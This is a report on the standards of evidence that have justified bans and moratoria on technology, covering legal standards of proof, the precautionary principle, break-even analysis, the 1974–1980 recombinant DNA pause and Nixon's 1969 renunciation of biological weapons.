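# What standards of evidence have justified outright bans on technologies and research

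## Bans, moratoria and standards of evidence

Governments have sometimes banned technologies or lines of research, and scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves to stop, on widely varying evidence. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms) because of a risk that nobody had demonstrated. In 1991 a United States appeals court threw out most of a federal ban on asbestos, although doctors had long since traced deaths to its fibres. Proof of harm has therefore been neither necessary for a halt nor enough to keep a ban in force. The outcome depends heavily on the rules for handling doubt and on the drawbacks of the ban itself. In artificial intelligence (AI), supporters and opponents of a halt now disagree about how much evidence a ban would need.

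### Kinds of halt

In this report, a ban is a prohibition with no set end, so it lasts until someone decides to lift it. A moratorium is a halt meant to last until a given date or until stated conditions are met. In a funding pause, a government stops paying for a kind of work without outlawing it, so anyone with private money can continue. A phase-out is a ban that takes effect in steps, usually through a schedule of falling limits that gives producers time to find substitutes.

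Official labels don't always match these meanings. A moratorium with no end date and no achievable condition for lifting it is a ban in practice. If lawmakers must renew a ban every few years, it is closer to a moratorium. Legal force also varies, and the biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 had no power to enforce it.

### How much proof, and whose

Arguments about bans often confuse the standard of proof with the burden of proof. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker may act on it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Courts have long had to distinguish the two, and two US Supreme Court cases show the difference.

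In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) described three standards of proof. The plaintiff in an ordinary dispute over money needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because society prefers to bear almost all the risk of error itself. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud and deportation. The Court decided that Texas had to meet this intermediate standard before it could confine a man to a mental hospital indefinitely. It thought a preponderance too little, since a mistake would hurt the man far more than the state. It also thought the criminal standard too much, and two of its reasons apply to technology as well. First, a criminal trial deals with "specific, knowable facts", whereas a finding that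 someone is dangerous is partly a prediction, and a standard that predictions can hardly ever meet would rule out most confinements in advance. Second, a mistaken confinement can be corrected, because doctors and relatives continue to observe the patient.

Shifting the burden of proof can reverse an outcome without any change in the evidence. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's 1994 opinion in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* dealt with a widow who claimed benefits on the ground that a work injury had caused her husband's death. Her husband, Michael Santoro, had injured his back and neck at work. Within months doctors diagnosed nerve cancer, and he died shortly afterwards. The administrative judge found the evidence on each side equally persuasive. Under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, a tie went to the claimant, so she won. The Supreme Court held that federal law placed the burden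 of proof on the person seeking benefits, so she lost.

Such ties are common with new technologies, because there is little evidence either way before a technology is widely used. A tie lets the technology go ahead if the regulator has to show danger, but blocks it if the developer has to show safety. O'Connor distinguished this burden of persuasion, which decides ties, from the burden of production, which only requires a party to present evidence. A regulator can take the milder course of making a firm run tests and hand over the results, without deciding every tie against it.

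### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to set a standard of evidence for restricting technology. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay action against serious harm. Its weak and strong versions differ enough that supporters and critics are often discussing different principles.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard weak version of the precautionary principle. It applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible damage", and it tells governments not to use gaps in the science as a reason to delay "cost-effective measures". Governments can still weigh costs, and Principle 15 neither requires them to act nor shifts the burden of proof.

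The *Wingspread Statement*, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998 after a meeting in Wisconsin, is stronger. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. How demanding that burden is depends on what the proponent has to show, and the statement gives no figure or test for this.

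*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Cass Sunstein, 2003) reports a finer classification of precautionary principles by the law professor Richard Stewart. The mildest version is only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. Others require a margin of safety or the best available control technology. The strictest, a "prohibitory" principle, forbids any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. This last version is specifically a rule for bans, and it requires little evidence of harm to justify a ban but very strong evidence of safety to avoid one.

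Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, which he regards as close to truisms, though useful against people who demand certainty before anything can be done. He objects to the strong versions because they give no guidance, rather than because precaution is expensive. If a possible risk is enough to forbid an action, he argues, the principle forbids both a ban and the thing banned whenever each carries risks. A slow and careful drug regulator protects patients from bad medicines but also lets people die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more fossil fuel. The asbestos ban raised a similar problem, since some of the likely substitutes were themselves carcinogenic. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice the conflict because they consider only one of the risks.

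Defenders have several replies. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a way to shift the burden of proof on safety to firms, which must then research the risks of what they make. This is an advantage, since the firm is usually best placed to do the research, but it doesn't help much where the ban itself harms people. A more direct reply is to reserve precaution for serious or irreversible harm, the threshold in the Rio text. That removes many of the awkward cases, because the ban puts money or convenience at risk while the technology threatens something nobody could restore. The philosopher Hopster adds that the threat must be a realistic possibility, a limit he thinks everyone working on the principle accepts.

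These limits only partly answer the objection. They work when only one of the options risks serious harm, but they don't settle the nuclear case, where an accident and a warmer climate are both serious and hard to reverse. Someone has to compare those two risks, which is easier with numerical estimates.

### The break-even probability

Regulators who can't measure a benefit sometimes ask how large it would have to be to justify a rule's costs. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, calls this breakeven analysis and recommends it when agencies lack the facts for an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. One of his examples is a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in cars. On most reasonable assumptions, its measurable costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation went ahead anyway, citing among other things the anguish of parents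 who back over their own children. Under breakeven analysis, the question is whether such considerations are worth enough to make up the difference.

For a ban, the unknown is usually the probability of harm. Let p be the probability that the harm occurs if there is no ban, L the loss if it does occur, B the benefit that the ban gives up, and e the share of the risk that the ban removes. Then:

- Without a ban, the expected loss is p × L.
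- The ban prevents a share e of that, which is e × p × L.
- The ban is worth its cost if e × p × L is greater than B.
- Dividing both sides by eL gives the break-even probability, p* = B/(eL).

A ban is expected to prevent more loss than it causes when the probability of harm is above p*. Suppose a ban would give up $10 billion in benefits, the harm would cost $1 trillion, and the ban would remove half of the risk. Then eL is $500 billion, and p* is 10/500, or 2%. A decision-maker with these figures could support a ban while thinking the harm unlikely, as long as they put its probability above 2%.

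The idea is old in American law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was at fault when the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. He wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of precautions (B) is less than the injury (L) multiplied by its probability (P), or B < PL, which is the same inequality with e set to 1.

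The value of e matters a lot for bans because work that stops in one country may continue in another. If the ban in the example removed only a tenth of the risk, p* would rise to 10%. If it removed less than a hundredth, p* would be above 100%, and no evidence of danger could justify the ban by this calculation. B should include any new harm from substitutes as well as the lost benefits, so that the calculation counts the risks that strong precaution leaves out.

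In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated how many attacks would otherwise have to occur each year to justify the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States added to its domestic counterterrorism spending after September 11, 2001. If the added spending removes half the risk, it would be justified by 0.15 nuclear attacks on a port a year, or one every six or seven years, at $1 trillion each. For attacks the size of September 11, at $200 billion each, the threshold is three every four years. They concluded that the increase had probably not been worth it. They credited existing security measures and a more watchful public with removing 45% of the risk, and credited the new spending only with the further reduction.

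The same test should be used to compare a ban with milder rules. Suppose, in the example above, that a licensing scheme would cost $2 billion and remove 40% of the risk, and that moving from licensing to a full ban would cost another $8 billion and remove another 10% of the original risk. The break-even probability for that move is 8/100, or 8%, four times the figure for the ban considered alone. Evidence that easily justifies some regulation may therefore fall well short of justifying a ban.

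Two cautions apply to any such figure. First, under the formula, a 1% chance of losing $1,980 is slightly better than a certain loss of $20, but Sunstein notes that most people would rather pay the $20. A society that feels this way about catastrophes may reasonably ban something even when the probability of harm is somewhat below p*. Second, L is rarely a single number. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, warns that breakeven analysis goes wrong when the likeliest level of harm is modest but there is a small chance of something far worse. If an accident has a 90% chance of costing $100 billion and a 10% chance of costing $10 trillion, p* is 20% using the likeliest loss, but a little under 2% using the average loss of $1.09 trillion. Farber doubts that agencies will reliably notice the worse case, and his examples include the oil-rig blowouts and the tsunami-driven nuclear meltdown that officials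 failed to foresee. Sunstein worries about the opposite mistake, in which people focus on vivid dangers without considering how probable they are. Both mistakes happen, so the psychology of risk doesn't provide a general argument for or against bans.

### Why a pause needs less evidence

The advantage of a pause comes from what people can learn while it lasts. Giving up fewer benefits does not by itself reduce the evidence needed, because a one-year halt also prevents only one year of risk. If the benefits and risk shrink in proportion, p* does not change.

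On the same figures, if there is a 1% chance that the technology is dangerous enough to cause the $1 trillion loss, a permanent ban prevents an expected $5 billion of loss but gives up $10 billion, so it isn't worthwhile. If a one-year pause would cost $0.5 billion, and experiments during that year would show for certain whether the danger is real, the pause has an expected net benefit of about $4.4 billion. There is a 99% chance that the experiments find no danger, in which case work resumes and only the $0.5 billion is lost. In the remaining 1% of cases they confirm the danger, and a ban then saves $500 billion at a cost of $10 billion. The pause would break even at a probability of roughly 0.1%, a twentieth of the threshold for the ban.

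Real research seldom gives so clear an answer, and the advantage shrinks as the answer gets less clear. If nobody studies the question during the pause, or if the only way to study it is to do the forbidden work, the pause is just a short ban. Some of its harms may also be permanent, as they are for patients who die while a useful drug is on hold. Still, the reasoning agrees with the Court's in *Addington*, which asked for less proof at the start partly because a mistake could be corrected later. It also makes it important to decide what evidence would end a halt, which is easy to neglect when the halt begins.

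### When the loss has no limit

The formula stops being useful when L grows without bound. As L rises, p* falls towards zero, and if the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any ban with a finite cost. The formula would then justify banning every technology for which someone can describe a route to human extinction, whether the danger is well supported or invented. If the ban itself also has some tiny chance of leading to a catastrophe, for instance by blocking a technology that would have prevented one, the expected losses are infinite on both sides and cannot be compared.

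Putting a finite price on extinction is of limited help in deciding whether to ban a technology. US agencies value a statistical life at about $9 million, which, as Sunstein explains, corresponds to people paying $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Multiplying that value by eight billion people gives $72 quadrillion. This stretches the figure far beyond its purpose, since it measures what people will pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Even if the total is accepted, a ban that cost $10 billion and halved the risk of extinction would break even at an initial risk of about one in 3.6 million, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that finely.

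For the largest harms, then, the size of the loss can't settle whether a ban is justified. The decision has to depend on the evidence that the harm could happen, and on whether anyone has observed part of it, shown a mechanism, or only offered an analogy. Even Sunstein, who describes the strong precautionary principle in order to attack it, assumes some threshold of scientific plausibility. For the weak version, he suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that slight evidence leads to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulatory controls. An outright ban would come at or near the top of that scale.

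### Five questions for every case

Past bans and pauses can be compared by asking the same things about each, as matters stood on the day of the decision:

1. What kind of evidence existed: observed damage, experiments, models, analogy or expert worry?
2. How strong was it, and what standard of proof did the decision-maker apply?
3. Who bore the burden of proof, the people who wanted the halt or the people who wanted to proceed?
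4. What did the ban cost, including any risks that came with the substitutes?
5. What finding or event would have lifted it?

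## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1980

The 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research grew out of worry about an experiment that never took place.

### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His laboratory was learning to join SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the joined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The bacteria would copy the viral genes each time they divided, giving her enough of the genes to work out what they did and how the virus caused tumours.

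Mertz described the plan in June 1971 during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack feared that a gut bacterium carrying its genes might escape and give people cancer. He and his colleague Joseph Sambrook drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the danger. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack and Sambrook never sent the letter because they feared that the laboratory's director, James Watson, would retaliate.

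The limited human evidence was somewhat reassuring. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, and many recipients had antibodies to it. About 100 scientists reviewed the subject in January 1973, at a first meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the information available by then on several million recipients suggested no change in the rate or type of cancer. But this evidence was about the virus itself, and didn't establish what would happen if bacteria carried the viral genes in people's intestines for years.

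Berg had already postponed the experiment in the autumn of 1971 because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In effect, he took the burden of proof on himself and set the standard of proof close to certainty. At the 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale was less strict and compared expected losses, as a break-even calculation does. He suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research could save. Watson was concerned about who would bear those losses, and replied that the dead could easily be people who had nothing to do with the work.

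### The Berg letter

By 1973, joining DNA had become much easier. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen used an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut the same way will join. They used it to combine two plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on), each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*. Scientists who heard about this at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

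His committee published its answer in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those strains did not already have.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

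They made a milder request about a third class of work, joining animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. They asked that such plans be "carefully weighed", because many animal cells contain DNA sequences that also occur in tumour viruses.

The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile experiments. Scientists had observed several parts of the mechanism behind this concern. *E. coli* lives in people and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. But nobody had shown that the whole sequence, from laboratory to illness, could happen.

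The Berg letter also said the pause should last until either the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The signatories asked NIH (the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research) to set up a committee that would oversee experiments on the hazards during the pause and write guidelines. They also wanted an international meeting early in 1975 to take stock.

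The moratorium was also narrow. Paul Berg stressed in an interview that a wide variety of experiments could continue (DNA Learning Center, *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*). The request was voluntary, yet the National Library of Medicine describes compliance as universal. Some Europeans suspected the motives behind it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were creating a "closed shop", in which they would follow up their own early results while keeping everyone else out.

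### From Asilomar to the NIH rules

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the research. On the second day Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

The evidence about the hazard had changed little, and the main advance was in containment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses crippled so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. Some participants worked late that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning. The participants could therefore rely on the letter's second condition, a way to prevent spread, while the first, a better evaluation of the hazard, remained largely unmet. Fredrickson points out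 that the scientists had put off the experiments most likely to provide that evaluation.

Brenner asked whether anyone believed that the work carried no hazard. That set a very high bar for proceeding without restrictions, and on the last morning the participants agreed to resume most experiments under safeguards and leave some on hold. Only four or five people, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, voted against the final statement. Fear of outside control was one reason so few objected. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had explained legal liability and said that the Secretary of Labor might gain authority over the research. An open letter from Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, called for public participation in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed it.

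The new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day and then spent most of 1975 writing detailed ones. Fredrickson, by then NIH director, later joked in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the committee's members had succeeded in "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". He issued the guidelines (NIH, 1976) on 23 June 1976. They bound NIH laboratories and everyone working on NIH grants and contracts, but not private companies.

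The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others two containment levels. The P level applied to the laboratory, and the EK level applied to the organism, a strain of *E. coli* called K-12 that laboratories had used for decades.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice, as in a hospital laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as avoiding aerosols and using safety cabinets for some steps |
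| P3 | Lower air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets with glove ports, airlocks, and showers on the way out |
| EK1 | Ordinary K-12, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | Weakened K-12, with an expected survival outside the laboratory of one bacterium in 100 million |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed safety tests in which animals eat it |

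To reach EK2, researchers could make the bacteria sensitive to sunlight and bile and dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. Even bacteria that met the target would pose some risk, because a litre of dense culture can hold about a trillion of them, and some 10,000 might survive if all of it escaped. That is one reason for combining the two kinds of containment.

At a public hearing in February 1976, the ethicist Daniel Callahan had asked who bore the burden of proof. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records his view that uncertainty should favour caution, because everybody is obliged to do no harm and nobody is obliged to do such research. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer added that an escaped organism, unlike the pesticide DDT, would keep multiplying after people stopped making it. The 1976 guidelines largely followed this reasoning.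 A researcher with no evidence either way had to use the assigned containment and needed NIH's approval before changing a project.

Some people thought the rules too weak. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The board's members included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar. This matters because the scientists had been criticized for judging their own case, while the residents had no careers at stake.

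### Falmouth, Ascot and the burden of proof

The first big change in risk assessment came from people who studied infections. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that experts at a June 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The reasoning was that a bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic, such as the ability to live in the gut and compete with the bacteria already there, and one added gene will not supply them all.

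Much of this was already known. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for the participants to absorb it. Fredrickson conceded that the scientists who wrote the guidelines should have consulted experts on infection. Some of the early fear therefore came from leaving those experts out. By the time of Falmouth, Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had argued in 1974 for tightening some of the restrictions, considered experiments in K-12 harmless and wanted the rules for them eased (Curtiss, 1977).

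Viruses took longer. In January 1978, NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) held a workshop at Ascot, England, where virologists concluded that cloning viral DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself, and usually less risky. This test was easier to meet than the one Brenner had posed at Asilomar, because it compared the new work with something laboratories already did and didn't require anyone to show that the risk was zero.

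In December 1978, NIH issued revised guidelines that lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted some classes of experiments, and set out a procedure for further changes. NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in an open meeting, and the NIH director then decided (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The committee grew from 14 scientists to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

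According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, the new guidelines also suggested moving the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. Without evidence either way about a particular gene in K-12, anyone who wanted stricter conditions than usual now had to justify them. The evidence on K-12 supported this change. Years of use and knowledge of how infections work had shown that harm was unlikely in general, so it was reasonable to ask for a specific reason to expect an exception. The case for the change was weaker for less familiar organisms.

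### The polyoma experiments

Meanwhile, scientists at NIH and in Europe were testing the original fear directly, using polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in rodents. If bacteria carrying polyoma DNA could infect a mouse, Pollack's worry about SV40 would look much more serious. Some opponents of the research also sued to stop the NIH study, but a federal judge refused to block it in March 1978.

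The NIH group first needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was on its own, outside bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) injected it into mice and found it 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus at starting an infection. A thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a typical mouse. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least 1,000 times as much, did not become infected. About 10% of newborn hamsters injected with the DNA developed tumours.

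Chan and others in the group then tested recombinants, and reported in *Science* in 1979 that molecules with a single copy of the polyoma genome were not infectious. Molecules with two copies were infectious, but at least ten million times less so than the virus. The number of copies matters because the virus's DNA is a circle. To insert one copy, researchers have to cut the circle open, which can break a gene the virus needs. Two copies end to end always contain one complete, unbroken genome, which a mouse cell can sometimes cut out and close up again. The double-copy molecules were therefore the harder test, and they were still at least 100 times less infectious than bare viral DNA.

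EMBO's two-year experiment, which involved the British laboratory for dangerous microbes at Porton Down, measured infection in cultured mouse cells. None of the recombinants was as infectious as polyoma DNA itself, and most were much less so.

In December 1979 two critics, Rosenberg and Simon, argued in *Nature* that the polyoma results pointed to a risk. They were right that the results did not show zero risk, since the double-copy molecules infected mice and the bare DNA caused tumours. In 1980, *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments* gave them some further support. Plasmids grown in *E. coli*, containing either the whole polyoma genome or one particular part of it, efficiently gave cultured rat cells the properties of tumour cells. A stretch of viral DNA too incomplete to start an infection could therefore still change a cell.

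But in these experiments researchers put the DNA straight into animals or cells, whereas Pollack had feared that a bacterium would transfer it to cells in someone's gut. The feeding results and the ten-million-fold drop both suggest that this route works very badly. Cloning made the viral genes much less dangerous than they were in the virus, which laboratories were already handling. Rosenberg and Simon's reading would support continued care with tumour-virus DNA, but it gives little support to the idea of a new epidemic.

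The critics' better argument was that too much remained untested. The experiments covered one virus and mostly one kind of bacterium. In other NIH-funded work, weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than expected, and researchers had not yet checked whether those strains passed DNA to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that dominate the gut.

### Did politics drive the relaxation?

In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright attributed the relaxation more to competition and politics than to evidence. The dates support her view. NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978, before the polyoma papers came out in 1979 and before EMBO's committee discussed its own results in February 1980. NIH probably knew its own scientists' findings before publication, but the published case for the revision rested mainly on expert judgment at the Falmouth and Ascot meetings.

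There is also direct evidence of pressure. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that in February 1976, before NIH had issued its first guidelines, EMBO's committee was already describing them as the strictest that would be necessary. By late 1977 French scientists had approval to clone pieces of an adenovirus (a kind of virus that causes respiratory infections) in a P3 laboratory, while the United States allowed such work only in P4. EMBO's representative pointed out this difference at an NIH hearing that December, and the *New York Times* reported it. The British advisory group on genetic manipulation, which included members of the public, received no official invitation to the Ascot meeting.

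Scientists also lobbied hard in Congress. Members had introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, but none became law. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) credited a campaign by scientists with persuading Senator Edward Kennedy to withdraw support from his own bill. Science for the People's article *Dealing With Experts* argued more generally that experts disagreed because the benefits and risks were partly speculative, so people's philosophy and material interests shaped their estimates.

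Wright's account explains the timing well and gives good reason to doubt that new experiments forced NIH to relax the rules. But the relaxation was not necessarily a mistake. The polyoma and EMBO results could have proved the people who relaxed the rules wrong, but didn't. NIH also went through more public procedure than it had in 1976, including two hearings and 170 written responses to the final proposal. Competition probably got the rules changed sooner, and the evidence that arrived afterwards mostly supported the change.

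### What the pause cost, and why it could end

The voluntary pause lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The National Library of Medicine says it slowed progress briefly. The years that followed were more disruptive. Fredrickson describes the guidelines as practically frozen for two and a half years, although they needed revising within six months. The lawsuits and the fight over legislation took up much of that time, and NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. In Heidelberg, Europe's new molecular biology laboratory built a high-containment facility that the relaxed rules soon made obsolete.

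Holding back disadvantaged some of the most careful researchers. Mertz gave up her cloning experiment in 1971. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, cloned animal DNA in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause, and named Cohen and Boyer as the inventors. Yi also reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. A voluntary halt gives an advantage to anyone who ignores it, and in this case the advantage grew as the commercial prospects improved.

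In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without any demonstrated hazard. The record from the period of strict containment is weak evidence of safety, because the precautions may have prevented accidents. The record after 1978 is more informative, because many experiments were exempt by then. Fredrickson argues that the scientists at Asilomar should not be judged by this later safety record, which they could not have known. Given what scientists knew in 1974, a short, narrow pause was a reasonable response to a possible mechanism of harm that nobody had tested.

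The pause could end because the call for it set conditions for lifting it, and scientists could meet those conditions without taking the risk they feared. Most of the research resumed using weakened bacteria before anyone had settled how dangerous it was. Scientists could test the danger in mice using polyoma, a virus not known to threaten people. Such a test was harder to arrange in later disputes over pathogen experiments, because the dangerous trait was often what researchers wanted to study. NIH also funded the great majority of the work, so it could enforce the rules that replaced the pause by withholding grants, and could loosen those rules step by step without waiting for Congress.

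## Biological weapons, 1969 to 1975

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, five years before molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments. The United States had spent 25 years developing these weapons, which use living organisms such as bacteria and viruses to kill people or make them ill. Critics of recombinant DNA had to argue that an experiment might hurt someone by accident, but nobody had to prove that weapons designed to do harm were dangerous. Nixon's advisers argued instead about whether the country had any use for them.

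No epidemic or laboratory accident prompted Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The accidents that preceded it involved chemical weapons. In 1968 a nerve-gas test at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah killed thousands of sheep, and in 1969 a nerve-agent leak on Okinawa exposed American soldiers. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) lists both among the reasons for the review that led to the ban, along with the use of tear gas in Vietnam and efforts at the United Nations to outlaw such weapons. But Nixon kept a chemical arsenal, so the accidents can't explain why he gave up the biological one.

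### The arsenal and the review

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the American stockpile came to pounds rather than tons. An inventory the next year included 220 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001). The military also stocked two incapacitants, agents intended to disable people without killing them. One caused a high fever that began within two to four days and lasted a week or more. A plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start producing agents within 30 days.

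Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered it on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59. The State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the President's science adviser and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency all took part, as did the Joint Chiefs. They ended up with four options for biological weapons:

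1. Keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons.
2. Keep only the incapacitating ones.
3. Keep only a research programme, for both attack and defence.
4. Keep only research for defence, with enough work on offensive methods to avoid being surprised by an enemy's advances.

Only the Joint Chiefs opposed the fourth option. Wheeler argued that the weapons helped to deter an attack and cost just $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. He also argued that Pine Bluff would take two to three years to reopen if it closed, and that the United States could not tell what its enemies had. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who represented the Chiefs in the earlier meetings, added that incapacitants might help troops capture an island. But Wheeler conceded to Nixon that the Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal defensive research programme.

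The other advisers wanted to give up the weapons. The President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended that summer that the country renounce offensive biological warfare and destroy its stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed this advice in October and urged Kissinger to publicize any such decision widely, because the public had become cynical about official policy. Laird wanted to renounce biological warfare but keep chemical weapons, which he considered a real deterrent. At the State Department, Ronald Spiers, who chaired the group that drafted the options, advised the Secretary of State to support Laird.

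### The case for renunciation

The case against the weapons started from doubts about control. DuBridge pointed out that an attack might take two weeks to show its effects, and retaliation perhaps two weeks more. Such uncertain timing makes a weapon of little use to a commander who has to capture a beach on a particular morning. DuBridge also said that scientists did not know how the agents would spread and were unsure about epidemics. On 30 October, Vincent McRae of the White House science office had said there was little data on how well the weapons would work even against an island, according to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969).

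Their slow effects also made biological weapons a poor deterrent. A country that cannot quickly detect or answer a biological attack gains little by threatening to reply in kind. The United States could already threaten a nuclear response. Kissinger's staff described the value of biological weapons for deterrence or retaliation as "doubtful at best" in their notes for the October meeting, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

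Mauroni considers the nuclear argument insufficient because a president without biological weapons might feel pushed towards a nuclear reply if an enemy used germs against American troops. Wheeler warned of the same danger. This is a fair objection to relying on nuclear threats alone, but a weaker reason to keep biological weapons. They took weeks to work and might miss their target, so they would hardly have been a dependable alternative. Conventional forces were also available.

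Incapacitants were useful mainly for striking first, which officials expected most countries, including allies, to regard as illegal. Vannoy acknowledged that some people would die, possibly children, the elderly and the already ill. An enemy in wartime might not recognize that the agent was mild, and might respond with a lethal weapon.

Another argument was that the United States would lose by helping to develop a cheap way to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons, which it could afford and most countries couldn't. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant at the arms control agency. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, the Army's biological laboratory in Maryland. An officer showed him a seven-storey building and explained that the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper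 than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that this was the best reason to stop.

Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard, wrote papers for him after Nixon won the election, and lobbied Congress. Others shared his view. In October 1969, Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, argued that the spread of biological weapons would reduce American power by offsetting the country's nuclear and conventional advantages (quoted in Wright 1990, *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*). At Kissinger's meeting that month, everyone agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones.

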